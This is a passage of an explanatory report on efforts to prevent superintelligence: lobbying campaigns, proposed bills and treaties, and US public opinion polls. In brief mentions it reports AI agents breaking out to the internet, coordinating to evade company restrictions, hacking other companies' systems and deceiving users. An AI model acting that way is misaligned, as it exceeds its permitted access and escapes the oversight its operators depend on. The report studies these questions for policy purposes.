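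The post's claim that ControlAI was more efficient than Zero Hour is just as sensitive to the inputs. ControlAI had roughly three staff working on Parliament, so each brought in about 31 signatories a year. The post gives Zero Hour "~1-2" such staff, which works out at 22 to 45 signatories each, so either group could have been more efficient.

ControlAI started from a much weaker position than the People's Pledge. When the Pledge launched, 61% of the public already wanted a referendum, and Boris Johnson signed within ten days. Before ControlAI's campaign, the post's research found only one sitting legislator anywhere who had signed a statement on extinction risk from AI, the American congressman Ted Lieu. Recruiting 125 people to such an unfamiliar cause is impressive for a small group, even if the campaign wasn't the fastest.

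### Do signatures measure influence?

The same comparison suggests that MPs' signatures are a poor guide to whether a campaign will change the law. MPs supported the Big Ask by signing a parliamentary motion, which takes almost no effort. But about 200,000 people also wrote to their MPs and more than 100 organisations joined the campaign, and Parliament passed the Climate Change Act in 2008. Zero Hour has the support of 192 MPs, about four times as many as ControlAI, but its bill has not become law. Campaigns can also lose supporters at an election. The Conservative Environment Network had more than 130 MPs at its peak and 49 after the 2024 election.

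Miotti and colleagues defend counting supporters. They argue that a new graduate can understand an instruction to increase a number, and that each public supporter makes it easier for the next to sign. They write that there is "no danger" of staff fooling themselves about their progress. But staff could know the exact total and still misjudge how much it matters, because a member of the Welsh legislature, who can't vote on bills at Westminster, adds as much to it as an MP does.

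Counting public declarations reduces this problem, because a legislator who gives a speech has to explain the danger in their own words. But a speech does not by itself change the law, and some of these legislators might have spoken anyway as AI got more news coverage. The post acknowledges both limits.

### Which arguments do legislators respond to?

García Martínez found that the names on the 2023 statement had the most immediate effect. Some legislators read down the list and remarked on Bill Gates. Opinion polls and press cuttings helped show that voters cared. Most people understood a comparison of AI with bridges, medicines and aircraft, whose makers must show that their products are safe before the public uses them. Many were surprised to learn that AI systems that deceive their users were not programmed to do so.

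The objections were often about people rather than technology. Some legislators suspected company heads of exaggerating the danger to attract investors, and she would answer that academics and former employees gave the same warning. One legislator was confident that a company's board would stop anything too dangerous. Chatbots also often seemed unimpressive. In the first months of the campaign, a staff member told her that ChatGPT was only good for chicken recipes.

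García Martínez had expected legislators to differ by party, but their backgrounds mattered more, such as whether they had studied computer science or worked on environmental problems. One legislator stopped her halfway through a meeting to ask what they could do about the risk. She now suggests a next step much earlier in the meeting.

The most disputed question is whether to mention extinction at all. Staff and MPs who saw the draft UK statement warned that nobody would sign anything containing the word. Some people did sign, but a version without the word might have attracted more, and nobody tested one. García Martínez has given well over 100 briefings, and her experience is useful. But it can't show which argument persuaded anyone, because she was judging her own meetings and legislators are usually too polite to say that an argument is bad.

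### What do MIRI and PauseAI do differently?

MIRI also favours plain speaking. *Isn't it smarter to avoid talking about extinction?*, on the website for Yudkowsky and Soares's book, If Anyone Builds It, advises people worried about superintelligence not to campaign on job losses or data centres' water use instead of extinction. It argues that doing so is dishonest and that listeners notice. ControlAI follows a similar rule and doesn't support moratoriums on data centres. Both groups differ in this from Food & Water Watch, which campaigns against data centres.

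MIRI focuses more on working out what governments should agree to. Its researchers drafted *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, which would halt dangerous advances but keep today's safe applications available. The two groups' work overlaps. ControlAI (2026) says its briefings led to hearings in the Canadian Parliament, where MIRI's Malo Bourgon testified.

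PauseAI relies more on volunteers, who organise protests and contact their own representatives. Torres (2026) used material from PauseAI and ControlAI to make a kit for people meeting members of Congress, with a plan for a 30-minute conversation and replies to common objections. Torres attributes some of the advice to "140+ congressional briefings", but these seem to be García Martínez's meetings with British legislators and their staff. Advice that works in London might not work in Washington, where members have far larger staffs and face much better-funded lobbying.

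### Washington before and after September 2026

ControlAI has worked in Washington since mid-2025 and says it has helped people send more than 195,000 messages to their elected officials. By spring 2026, with little more than one full-time employee there, it had met 18 of the 535 members of Congress in person and briefed more than 90 congressional offices, so most of its contact was with staff.

Legislators were already uneasy about AI before extinction drew their attention. At a congressional roundtable in April, one worried about federal workers giving sensitive data to chatbots and another about AI-generated pornography, according to *Lawmakers gathered quietly to talk about AI* (2026), from Rep. Min's office. Extinction became a major topic in Washington only in September, after Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic. Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026) adds that an OpenAI agent's attack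 on the AI company Hugging Face had already alarmed people there.

Solender (2026) reports in *Congress gripped by AI panic after doomsday warnings* that dozens of members of Congress, mostly Democrats, called for urgent action within days of the resignation. The following week, Bernie Sanders and Steve Bannon both attended an AI summit in Washington (Curi, 2026, *AI alarm brings Bernie, Bannon together at D.C. summit*). The resignation seems to have done more to move legislators in a week than a year of briefings had. The briefings may still have helped, because legislators who already knew the argument could respond faster, but nobody has measured this.

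Republican leaders, who controlled both chambers, gave no sign of treating the risk as urgent, and many Democrats spoke of addressing it in 2027 if they won a majority. Raw Story's *'I'm not buying it'* (2026) reported that some Republicans dismissed the warnings as a money grab. A senior Democrat on one committee told Solender anonymously that people who make such extreme predictions usually undermine their own credibility, a reaction British staff had warned ControlAI about.

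### The industry's access and money

Campaign groups approach legislators, but AI companies mostly talk to ministers. Official records from October 2024 to December 2025 show at least 530 meetings about AI between UK ministers and the industry or its supporters, according to lgonza and a co-author. The campaign group ControlAI had about one. At the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology, which leads on AI, the industry accounted for 314 of 350 such meetings.

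These figures aren't directly comparable with ControlAI's 160 meetings, because the group mainly approached backbench MPs and peers, whose meetings don't appear in the records. Ministers also have ordinary reasons to meet AI companies, such as investment and public services, so the 530 meetings weren't necessarily all attempts to prevent regulation. But ministers largely decide which bills get enough parliamentary time to become law, so access to them is worth more than access to backbenchers. ControlAI has briefed the prime minister's office and given it a draft bill, and it plans to approach the executive more often.

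In the United States, the industry also spends heavily on elections. García Martínez cites a New York Times report that technology companies and investors were putting up to $200 million into two new super PACs, political committees that can spend unlimited amounts on campaigning, before the 2026 midterms. They aimed to unseat politicians who seemed not supportive enough of AI development. She also cites a count of 299 federal lobbyists working for Amazon, Alphabet, Meta and OpenAI in 2024. That count overstates lobbying on AI, since the first three companies also lobby on matters such as tax and competition law. OpenAI had 18 of the 299, still many times ControlAI's staff in Washington.

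Miotti and colleagues estimate that $50 million a year would give ControlAI about a 10% chance of achieving an international ban, and that $500 million would raise it to about 30%. These figures are guesses, and the people making them are seeking donations. They think they need less money than most political campaigns because almost nobody wants to die, so no large group has an interest in opposing them.

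People may oppose a ban because they think extinction is very unlikely or expect a ban to fail, not because they want extinction, and companies can pay to promote those views. The podcast guests whom Koçak and colleagues studied also disagreed far more about causes and forecasts than about values.

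## What laws and treaties have been proposed to prevent superintelligence?

No country had banned superintelligence by December 2026, though legislators in London and Washington had proposed doing so. American nonprofits had also asked a court to halt work on the most advanced models.

| Proposal | What it would do | Position in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| UK amendment NC12 (March 2026) | Create emergency powers to shut AI systems down | Apparently not law |
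| UK bill on superintelligence (2026) | Ban it | The government rejects a ban |
| Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act, S. 2938 (2025) | Test advanced AI and prepare options for preventing superintelligence | Not passed |
| Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act, S. 5493 and H.R. 10538 (September 2026) | Ban superintelligence and pause other advanced AI | Not passed |
| Draft treaty by MIRI researchers (November 2025) | Halt progress towards superintelligence worldwide | No government has adopted it |
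| Lawsuit by Public Citizen and others (November 2026) | Block further development of the most advanced models | Less than a month old |

The American bills will lapse when the current Congress ends on 3 January 2027, unless it passes them first. Their sponsors can reintroduce them in the next Congress.

### Britain's amendment and bill

ControlAI helped to draft amendment NC12 ("new clause 12"). Emergency shutdown powers are much weaker than a ban, because a government could use them only after noticing that something was wrong. They might stop a misbehaving system like today's, but not a superintelligence that had hidden its intentions or copied itself elsewhere.

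*The Growing Push to Ban Superintelligent AI* (Perrigo, 2026) reported on 8 September that bills in Britain and the United States proposed a ban. That month the British government rejected a request from more than 70 MPs and peers to support one. Ministers largely control parliamentary time, so a bill they oppose can draw attention to the issue but has little chance of becoming law.

### Earlier American bills

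The risk had appeared in American bills before 2026. One of them, S. 2938, would set up a federal testing programme to help Congress judge whether AI could reach superintelligence, escape human control or "pose existential threats to humanity", according to the text on Congress.wiki. The programme would also develop options for preventing superintelligence, up to and including nationalisation. The Senate had not debated the bill on the floor by June 2026, according to LegisLetter's *S. 2938*.

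*The AI Research and Threat Assessment Act*, from the Office of Rep. Sherman, describes a House bill about the possibility that AI becomes a "creature" with its own objectives rather than a tool in human hands. This is the distinction between misalignment and misuse. Sherman links the danger to AI becoming self-aware, but a system can pursue a harmful goal without being conscious, so the extinction argument doesn't depend on self-awareness.

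Senator Bernie Sanders first used warnings of catastrophe to support a different remedy, the *Artificial Intelligence Data Center Moratorium Act* (2026), introduced in the U.S. Senate on 25 March. The findings in its *Section by Section* (2026) summary include Elon Musk's comparison of AI to "summoning the demon" and his prediction that AI and robots will replace all jobs. By September, Sanders had made superintelligence itself his main target.

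### What the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act contains

Sanders, an independent from Vermont, and Greg Casar, a Texas Democrat who chairs the Congressional Progressive Caucus, unveiled the bill on 23 September 2026. *Sanders superintelligence ban would pause AI and jail violators* (Stan, 2026) reports that the bill defines superintelligence as a system that either beats human cognitive performance in most domains or tasks, or could plan and carry out the destruction or disempowerment of humanity.

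The bill would ban such systems permanently. It would also immediately pause work on any system whose training takes 10²⁵ or more arithmetic operations. The pause would last until a new Department of Artificial Intelligence was fully staffed and had set clear rules. Congress would have to fund the department, so opponents of AI could prolong the pause by withholding the money.

After the pause, a company would need a charter from the department to build or sell advanced AI. It would have to submit its plans before starting development and get final approval before releasing a system to the public, according to Roll Call's *AI ‘superintelligence’ ban proposed by Casar, Sanders* (2026). The department would also work with the State Department to seek international agreements banning superintelligence.

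People who broke the law could go to prison for up to 20 years, a penalty Sanders and Casar compare to the existing ones for unlawfully developing nuclear weapons. Companies would face the "corporate death penalty", a term that usually means forced dissolution. The criminal penalties would cover reckless violations as well as intentional ones, so a developer could be guilty without meaning to build a banned system.

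### Would the bill ban today's AI?

The definition changed during September. In Sanders and Casar's 3 September summary, a system only had to "match or exceed" human performance "across a broad range of domains or tasks", which some current models arguably do. On the same day, OpenAI released Astra, a model that its president, Greg Brockman, said could be powerful enough to qualify as artificial general intelligence, according to Axios' *Bernie Sanders floats ban on superintelligent AI* (2026). Under the first wording, the ban might have applied immediately to a product already on sale.

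Under the later wording, a system must exceed people, not just match them. Whether a current model does so depends on which people a court compares it with. A model that beats the average adult at 70 tasks out of 100, but the best specialist at only 15, would be a superintelligence compared with the average adult and nowhere near one compared with the specialists. The usual definition avoids this problem by requiring a system to greatly outperform the best humans at nearly everything.

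But the bill also bans systems with a "superintelligence precursor characteristic", and this part applies more easily to current AI. Reason's *Bernie Sanders’ ‘superintelligence’ ban would criminalize today’s AI* (2026) quotes the text, which covers any characteristic that "could lead to" superintelligence and lists six. Nobody, including companies working internally, could develop, possess, fund or deploy a system that displayed even one of them. The first is "the capacity to automate or greatly accelerate" AI research and development. Others include the ability to deceive people, help design weapons of mass destruction and modify its own functions.

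When the sponsors announced the bill, they said that today's models "can automate research to build smarter AI" and can get round restrictions to hack into computers. Both abilities are on the bill's list of traits. Reason magazine concludes that the bill would outlaw systems that leading companies already use. Anthropic's figures on how much of its research is now done by AI support that conclusion.

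Casar says the bill would not pause all AI, and that AI could bring medical breakthroughs. The bill would probably not affect narrow medical systems, but general-purpose models are harder to exempt. The sponsors want the new agency to supervise the removal of dangerous capabilities, but a model's ability to do AI research comes largely from the same programming skill that makes it useful for writing ordinary software.

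Reason also objects that the bill bans systems for what they could do rather than for harm they have done. This is a fair complaint about vague wording such as "could lead to", but it can't be a general principle that covers extinction, because a law that applied only after the harm would come too late.

### September 2026, day by day

| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| 3 September | Sanders and Casar announce their bill, and OpenAI releases Astra |
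| Week of 7 September | Jacob Coxon resigns from Anthropic, and his colleague Evan Hubinger supports his warning |
| 10 September | President Trump dismisses the danger of extinction |
| 12 September | Anthropic's chief executive calls for slower progress |
| 15–16 September | Sanders speaks at an AI conference in Washington, then hosts a briefing for senators |
| 22 September | Trump tells the United Nations that the United States is winning the AI race |
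| 23 September | Sanders and Casar unveil the bill |

Coxon said that AI developers think AI could kill everyone by the end of the decade. Hubinger agreed and put the chance of this happening within ten years at more than 10%. The public learned from these statements what some insiders believed, but neither statement contained new technical evidence.

Reuters' *More U.S. lawmakers seek new AI rules* (2026) reports that members of both parties responded within days. Senator Mark Kelly, an Arizona Democrat, said Washington "needs to wake up and take this seriously". Senator Ted Cruz, a Texas Republican, pointed to legislation on AI's "catastrophic risks". Anna Paulina Luna, a Florida Republican, asked the Speaker of the House to convene a special session on AI. These responses did not commit the lawmakers to a ban.

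Trump said on 10 September that he had no concerns about AI causing human extinction. At the United Nations he repeated his opposition to a "globalist scheme to control" AI and said that "whoever wins superintelligence wins". He thus accepts that superintelligence would be enormously powerful, but assumes that the country that builds it would control it.

### What was already under way?

The resignation can't have caused the Sanders–Casar bill, because the permanent ban, the pause, the new agency and the 20-year sentences were already in the 3 September announcement from the Office of Sen. Bernie Sanders, *Sanders, Casar to Introduce Legislation to Ban Artificial Superintelligence*. The announcement pointed instead to incidents in which, as OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta had acknowledged, their AI hacked into other companies' systems. It also said that over 1,000 agents at OpenAI had reached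 the internet on their own and coordinated to break the company's restrictions, and that OpenAI took nearly two weeks to notice.

These incidents also prompted a milder proposal, the Stop Rogue AI Act, which would have a federal standards agency publish voluntary guidelines for using AI agents safely. Common Dreams reports that Josh Gottheimer, a Democrat, and Mike Lawler, a Republican, introduced it on the day of the Sanders announcement.

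The resignation prompted Luna's request and other public calls for action, but its effect on policy is harder to isolate. The Associated Press' *‘It doesn’t take a genius to say, 'slow it down''* (2026) reports that possible presidential candidates rushed out AI proposals that month. Maryland's governor, Wes Moore, announced a plan to regulate AI, and Gavin Newsom of California signed an order to implement an existing state law faster. But they were also reacting to the incidents and the companies' own warnings, and the midterm elections were weeks away.

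Employees of several leading AI companies endorsed the bill when it came out. They included Swante Scholz, a software engineer at Google DeepMind, who said the most likely outcome of current development was "an existential catastrophe for humanity". The Associated Press judged the bill unlikely to pass in a Republican-controlled Congress that had struggled to agree on much weaker rules. The Alliance for Secure AI, an advocacy group, praised the sponsors for taking superintelligence seriously but wanted "a more measured approach".

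In early November, just after METR published its assessment of Anthropic, Casar posted "Ban RSI". RSI stands for *recursive self-improvement*, in which AI designs better AI. The term appears once in his bill, without a definition.

### MIRI's treaty and how it would work

A national ban leaves other countries free to keep developing superintelligence. In November 2025, four MIRI researchers published *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, a full draft treaty for a coalition led by the United States and China. The two countries would run an executive council, which other powerful states could later join, and would use sanctions and export controls against countries that stayed out. The draft also allows for disrupting another country's work on superintelligence if necessary.

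The treaty would limit the computing power used to train a model. Anyone could train a model with fewer than 10²² operations. Between 10²² and 10²⁴, developers would need approval and monitoring, and anything larger would be illegal. The American bill's pause begins at ten times that upper limit. DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model released in early 2025, took about 4 × 10²⁴ operations to train. A new model on that scale would break the treaty but not fall under the American pause.

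Inspectors would check compliance mainly by tracking AI chips, which are expensive, specialised and made by only a few companies. Governments would first find existing chips through sales records, electricity consumption, intelligence work and tips from whistleblowers, then track new ones from the factory. Nobody could keep more than the equivalent of 16 H100s (a common Nvidia AI chip) outside a monitored facility. Inspectors there would check whether the chips were running existing models, which the treaty allows, or training new ones.

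The limit of 16 chips makes cheating slow. An H100 can perform roughly 10¹⁵ operations a second. At half that speed, 16 of them would need about two weeks to reach 10²² operations and about four years to reach 10²⁴. Someone could link 100 such groups, or 1,600 chips, and reach 10²⁴ in two weeks if the connections caused no delay. But the chips would cost about $50 million at the paper's prices, and somebody might notice the purchase.

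Limits on computing power also weaken as training methods improve. If the computing power needed for a given level of ability falls by two-thirds each year, a model that needs 10²⁵ operations to train today will need only 10²⁴ in about two years. The treaty therefore bans research that would advance AI towards superintelligence or make cheating easier to hide.

Restrictions on algorithm research are the hardest part to verify, because a researcher can develop a better algorithm on a whiteboard, whereas chips are physical objects that need electricity. The proposal includes interviews and protection for whistleblowers, which would probably expose large secret projects more often than small ones. Under the proposal, the halt would also begin before AI can automate AI research. Given how much of that work AI now does at Anthropic, the time left for such a treaty may be short. The objection that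 nobody could verify a ban is therefore weak for large training runs today, but it gets stronger as smaller runs become more powerful.

The paper concedes that governments do not yet have the political will for such a treaty, and proposes a staged version that they could build up to.

### A lawsuit against the companies

Some opponents of superintelligence have gone to court. On 12 November 2026, Public Citizen and other nonprofits sued OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and SpaceX's AI division in San Francisco, according to Claims Journal's *OpenAI, Google, Anthropic Hit With Lawsuit Seeking Halt to Frontier AI Development* (2026). The plaintiffs rely on California's laws against unfair business practices and cite warnings from the companies' own leaders that AI could threaten humanity.

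The warnings are useful evidence that the companies knew of the danger. But private plaintiffs who sue under California's unfair competition law generally have to show that they have already lost money or property. A possible future catastrophe doesn't meet that test on its own, so the nonprofits will probably need to prove present harm too.

### Would a ban hand the lead to China?

This objection applies to the American bill because its pause would begin without waiting for any other country. MIRI's researchers estimate that if the United States stopped alone, the nearest Chinese company might catch up in around six months. Casar acknowledged that people in the industry oppose a pause without an international agreement, but answered that no other industry relies on voluntary commitments based on companies' own tolerance for risk. That is a good argument for binding rules, but it doesn't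 address the concern that a Chinese company could catch up during an American pause.

A better reply is that a country gains nothing by being first to build a machine it can't control. This persuades only people who accept that alignment may fail. Someone who expects the operators to stay in control of the machine, as Trump seems to, will still see a pause by one country as surrender. The MIRI researchers largely accept the objection, which is why they insist on a halt in every country, even though that would give up the American lead.

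China's willingness to take part is uncertain, but its official language has changed. In November 2026 Qiushi, the Communist Party's theory journal, published *What practical challenges does global AI governance face?* The essay warns that the most advanced models already show signs of escaping human constraints and that an intelligence explosion could threaten human survival. Matt Sheehan of the Carnegie Endowment called this the strongest language on existential risk to appear in an outlet this authoritative, according to LessWrong's *Trump on superintelligence* (2026).

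That month China's economic planning agency also promised faster AI legislation and safety standards, as ifeng reported in *China fits AI with a "safety valve"* (2026). An essay and a promise of standards fall short of an offer to stop, but they make it harder to argue that Chinese leaders would dismiss the subject if Washington raised it. Ro Khanna, the senior Democrat on the House committee on the Chinese Communist Party, has asked for an agreement with China on "basic inspections and safety standards", a more modest step than a ban.

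### What would a ban cost?

MIRI's researchers admit that their treaty would give up useful AI, impose costs on industry and financial markets, risk leaking secrets to inspectors and give authoritarian governments some new opportunities. They think racing towards superintelligence is worse, and that even a 10% chance of extinction would be unacceptable. They say many experts put the chance of extinction at around 10%, but the median estimate in the AI Impacts survey was 5%, for extinction or disempowerment.

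How long a halt can be justified depends on how much it reduces the risk of extinction. About 60 million people die each year. If more advanced AI would prevent a tenth of those deaths, each year of delay would mean 6 million more deaths. A halt that lowered the chance of extinction by one percentage point would save 82 million people in expectation, which would justify a delay of almost 14 years. The halt that MIRI researchers propose could last decades. On the same assumptions, a 30-year halt would mean 180 million more deaths, and it would have to lower the risk by at least 2.2 percentage points to be justified.

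## Does the public accept the warning, and what changes minds?

Most Americans tell pollsters they are concerned that AI could threaten human survival, but hardly any name AI as the country's biggest problem. Experiments suggest that people new to the subject change their minds most easily.

Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) came out on 30 September, three weeks after Jacob Coxon's resignation from Anthropic put extinction in the news. It found that 73% of American adults were very concerned (38%) or somewhat concerned (35%) that future AI systems "could potentially threaten human survival", while 25% were not so concerned or not concerned at all.

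People with very different estimates of the risk can agree with a question that says "could potentially", just as they could sign the Center for AI Safety's 2023 statement. The 73% figure therefore doesn't measure how many Americans think extinction is likely.

Some of them may also have had a different danger in mind. When the same poll asked respondents which worried them more, 52% chose people using AI to harm humanity and 33% chose autonomous AI agents doing so. The first is misuse, while the extinction argument is mainly about misalignment. The 52% may fear autonomous agents too, since the question asked only which worry was greater.

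A Politico poll of over 2,000 adults that month asked how likely disaster was, rather than how concerned people were. Landymore (2026), in *The Majority of Americans Are Now Terrified of AI*, reports that about two-thirds saw at least a "moderate" chance that advanced AI could destroy humanity. 17% were "almost certain", and 22% saw a very small chance or none. Even the 17% figure is hard to interpret, because someone can be almost certain that AI *could* destroy humanity without believing that it will. CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* (2026), from 18 September, found that most Americans worry that AI will act on its own to harm people, but that harm could range from a hacked bank to extinction.

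### Concerned, likely or a priority?

Several polls from 2023 show how much the wording matters. YouGov (2023) asked people how concerned they were about AI ending the human race. Eleven days later Rethink Priorities (2023), a research group, asked how likely people thought extinction was. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* gives the result of a July poll that asked voters whether they agreed with the Center for AI Safety's one-sentence statement.

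| What people said | Who answered | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority | 1,001 voters, July | 70% |
| They are very or somewhat concerned that AI will end the human race | 20,810 adults, April | 46% |
| Extinction caused by AI is at least moderately likely within 50 years | 2,444 adults, April | 22% |
| Extinction caused by AI is at least moderately likely within 10 years | The same 2,444 adults | 9% |

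A campaign group could quote the top row and an AI company could quote the bottom row, and both would be accurate. The rows are compatible because a person can think extinction is unlikely but still worry about it and want governments to work on it.

People also agree quite readily that many things might wipe out humanity. In an early YouGov poll, 44% called AI at least somewhat likely to do so, but 70% said the same of nuclear weapons, 62% of an act of God and 25% of an alien invasion. When Rethink Priorities asked for the most likely cause of human extinction, AI ranked last of the five threats named.

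Concern about AI ending the human race didn't rise steadily as AI improved. In April 2023, 46% of adults were concerned, compared with 43% that November, when YouGov (2023) asked 1,989 adults. In a late 2024 survey of 1,110 adults, described in MarketingProfs' *How Concerned Are Americans About AI?*, 36% were concerned. The share was 49% among respondents who said they knew a great deal about AI, so ignorance of the technology doesn't explain the worry.

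Polls from outside the United States reveal less about people's views on extinction. YouGov's *Britons are increasingly worried about the impact of AI* followed the September warnings. But the impact of AI includes jobs, schools and much else, so people could become more worried about it without thinking about extinction.

### Are the parties moving apart?

According to YouGov's *Liberals are increasingly likely to worry about AI ending humanity*, the share of liberals concerned about AI ending humanity rose from 42% in 2023 to 61% in September 2026. The share of conservatives hardly changed, going from 45% to 44%.

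Other polls that month also found a partisan gap, though its size varied. In the Politico poll, 70% of people who had voted for Kamala Harris in 2024 saw at least a moderate chance that AI could destroy humanity, compared with 60% of Trump voters. The two groups were equally likely to be "almost certain". YouGov's *Many Americans expect big benefits from AI but concerns are rising quickly* (2026), from 18–21 September, found a wider gap on a broader question, with 53% of Democrats calling the risks of AI very serious, compared with 45% of independents and 29% of Republicans.

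The division seems fairly new, but it didn't begin with the September warnings. Clearer Thinking collected data on 16 worries about AI in October 2025 and found that politics had no significant effect on overall concern. Around March 2026, YouGov asked about "a technology" ending the human race, without naming AI, and 46% of Democrats were concerned, compared with 37% of Republicans. Rutgers' *Americans Use Artificial Intelligence, but They Don’t Want It in Charge* (2026) reports that attitudes have shifted along party lines since late 2024. Democrats were more trusting then, with 56% confident that AI would act in the public interest, compared with 45% of Republicans.

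People may be following politicians they support. President Trump opposes slowing AI down, so Democrats have a partisan reason to worry more and Republicans to worry less. The timing fits this explanation, but none of these polls tests it. Democrats might also have reacted to AI itself, or to the companies that sell it.

The two sides agree more about the pace of development. The Associated Press report *Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast* (Ortutay and Sanders, 2026) describes a poll, published on 8 October, in which 64% of adults thought AI was developing too fast, 27% thought the pace was about right and 8% thought it too slow. The worry was bipartisan.

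### Do people want AI slowed or stopped?

Support for a halt depends on the alternatives pollsters offer. The Future of Life Institute (2025), which campaigns to prohibit superintelligence, asked in its own poll about an immediate pause. The other two polls in the table are from September 2026.

| Poll | What it asked | Support for a halt |
|---|---|---|
| Future of Life Institute | Whether people support an immediate pause until developers prove advanced AI is safe | Just under two-thirds |
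| Politico | Whether AI is now advanced enough that development should pause | 48% |
| Quinnipiac University Poll | Which of four options on pace comes closest to their view | 30% |

The 30% wanted companies to stop developing powerful AI until someone can evaluate its safety. Another 47% wanted them to slow down, so 77% wanted development to slow or stop. The Politico poll seems not to have offered slowing down as an option. In that poll, 86% of Harris voters and 84% of Trump voters chose either pausing or continuing to build, which leaves little room for any answer except "don't know".

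In the institute's poll, nearly three-quarters of adults also supported slow, heavily regulated development. If everyone answered both questions, more than a third must have supported both this and the pause. Many people apparently want somebody to restrain the companies and don't mind much how. This would also explain why 86% in the Quinnipiac University Poll backed independent safety standards even if the standards slow development. A campaign group can fairly claim that most Americans want AI to move more slowly, but whether most want it stopped depends on the question asked.

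### Where AI ranks among voters' priorities

As with the surveys of AI researchers, answers to a direct question don't show what people were already thinking about. In the Associated Press poll, about eight in ten adults said it was extremely or very important for the government to keep AI under human control. They didn't have to choose between issues to say so, because a person can call every issue on a list very important.

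But few people pick AI when a poll makes them choose between issues. In June, Echelon Insights (2026) asked voters to pick the biggest and second biggest from a list of issues. Only 1% picked AI as the biggest and 3% as the second biggest, while 46% picked the cost of living as one of the two. In July, the Pew Research Center (2026) asked registered voters to name, without a list, the one issue they most wanted congressional candidates to discuss. Of these voters, 29% named economic matters. AI doesn't appear in the published results, which include only issues named by at least 4%.

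Both polls came before September, so they can't show whether the warnings made AI a higher priority. Later polls suggest that it still wasn't near the top. Gallup's *The Issues Voters Say Matter Most This Midterm* (Saad, 2026), published on 29 October, found that the economy, healthcare and the war with Iran were voters' top concerns. On election day, according to PBS News' *AP Voter Poll* (2026), about four in ten voters named the economy as the most important issue and about three in ten named the state of democracy, which leaves at most three in ten for all other issues.

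AI did matter in some local politics, through data centres. Gallup's *Americans Oppose AI Data Centers in Their Area* (Jones, 2026) reported that in May seven in ten Americans opposed building an AI data centre in their area, and 48% of all Americans strongly opposed it. Exit polls in CBS News' *Data centers were not winners in the 2026 elections* (2026) also found big majorities of voters against them. But someone can oppose a data centre because of its noise or its effect on electricity bills, so these results aren't evidence that concern about extinction changed votes.

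An issue can decide an election only if voters think the candidates differ on it. Ortutay and Sanders report that few Americans believe one party would handle AI better than the other, although 67% disapprove of Trump's performance on AI. A voter who cares deeply about extinction may therefore have no clear reason to switch parties.

Congressional aides had noticed how little voters talked about AI. In April, only 6% of the senior aides surveyed for Punchbowl News' *The Canvass Capitol Hill* (2026) expected AI or data centres to be among voters' top three issues in the midterms, while 93% expected inflation to be. This helps explain why a campaign can get sympathetic replies from Congress without getting a bill passed.

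Priorities can change quickly, though. Speakers discussing The Argument magazine's 2026 voter poll compared AI with abortion. Polls had shown that overturning *Roe v. Wade* would be unpopular, but how badly it would hurt Republicans became clear only after it happened. One speaker feared that only a crisis would make people care about AI in the same way. Relying on a crisis to prompt action would be a poor way to prevent extinction, unless the crisis was small enough to survive.

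### One evening at Harvard

On 11 March 2026 Nate Soares of MIRI gave a 13-minute talk at Harvard arguing that superintelligent AI threatens humanity with extinction. He then spent about 35 minutes in conversation with Greg Kestin, who teaches physics there and raised common counterarguments, before taking audience questions. About 180 people attended. Kestin and Soares surveyed them before and after, and could match both sets of answers for 89 people.

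People estimated the chance of extinction or similarly severe disempowerment, assuming that AI companies would proceed largely unimpeded. The median estimate rose from 50% to 70%, and the mean from 50.5% to 56.9%. The mean is the better guide because people chose from seven ranges, so the median's 20-point rise was a move of only one range. Fifty-four people stayed in the same range, 29 moved up and 6 moved down.

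| How much they knew about the subject before | People | Moved up | Moved down | Average change in percentage points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A little | 15 | 60% | 0% | +12 |
| A moderate amount | 31 | 39% | 10% | +10 |
| A great deal | 32 | 22% | 3% | +3 |
| Expert, by their own account | 10 | 0% | 20% | −4 |

People who knew little changed their views most, and their confidence in their answers also rose most. The experts' fall comes from only two people, which is too few to interpret. The overall pattern fits the 2022 forecasting tournament, in which participants who spent months on the arguments hardly changed their views.

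The study had no comparison group, so it can't separate the effect of the arguments from the effect of the event itself. A sceptical speaker might have moved the same newcomers just as far in the other direction. People who had just listened to Soares, a co-author of the paper, may have felt some pressure to agree, even though they answered anonymously. Of the 129 people who filled in the first survey, 40 couldn't be matched to a second one. If unconvinced people were more likely to leave early or skip the second survey, the true average change was smaller.

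The audience was also far from typical. Before Soares spoke, 93% agreed that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority, compared with about 40% of Harvard undergraduates who answered the same question in 2024. After the event, 96% agreed, and strong agreement had risen from 73% to 85%, so on this question the event mainly strengthened a view that people already held.

### Do headlines about extinction persuade people?

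Randomised experiments avoid some of these problems because they assign messages to participants at random. *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (Hoes and Gilardi, 2025) reports three such experiments, run online between February and June 2024. They included 10,800 people, 9,300 in the United States and 1,500 in Britain.

Participants in three groups each saw five news headlines with short opening texts. One group read about threats to humanity's existence, another about immediate harms such as bias and misinformation, and the third about AI's benefits. A control group read nothing. The researchers had ChatGPT rewrite real headlines in the style of *The New York Times* so that the texts would differ in topic but not style.

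Afterwards, participants rated what AI was capable of causing, how likely various outcomes were within ten years, and how large their impact would be. Headlines about existential risk raised ratings of AI's ability to cause a catastrophe by 0.28 points on a five-point scale in the first study and 0.25 in the third. On a ten-point scale, the effect was 0.31 points, and the evidence for it was much weaker.

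The warning therefore works, but reading a few headlines changes people's views only slightly. Participants still rated existential risks well below immediate ones, both on whether AI could cause them and on how likely they were. Hoes and Gilardi describe no follow-up, so the effect could have faded within days. It could also have been larger if people had read such headlines every day for months. The samples came from a paid online panel balanced for gender and ideology, not a random sample of the public.

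These experiments didn't vary who delivered the message, so they can't show whether people would believe a retired scientist sooner than the head of an AI company. The answer matters to campaigners who rely on lists of famous names, but polls give only a hint of it. In the Quinnipiac University Poll, 74% of Americans had little or no trust in the leaders of AI companies, but only 26% in the Politico poll thought those leaders' warnings were a marketing stunt. Many people seem to distrust the companies but take the warning seriously anyway.

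### Does extinction talk distract from present harms?

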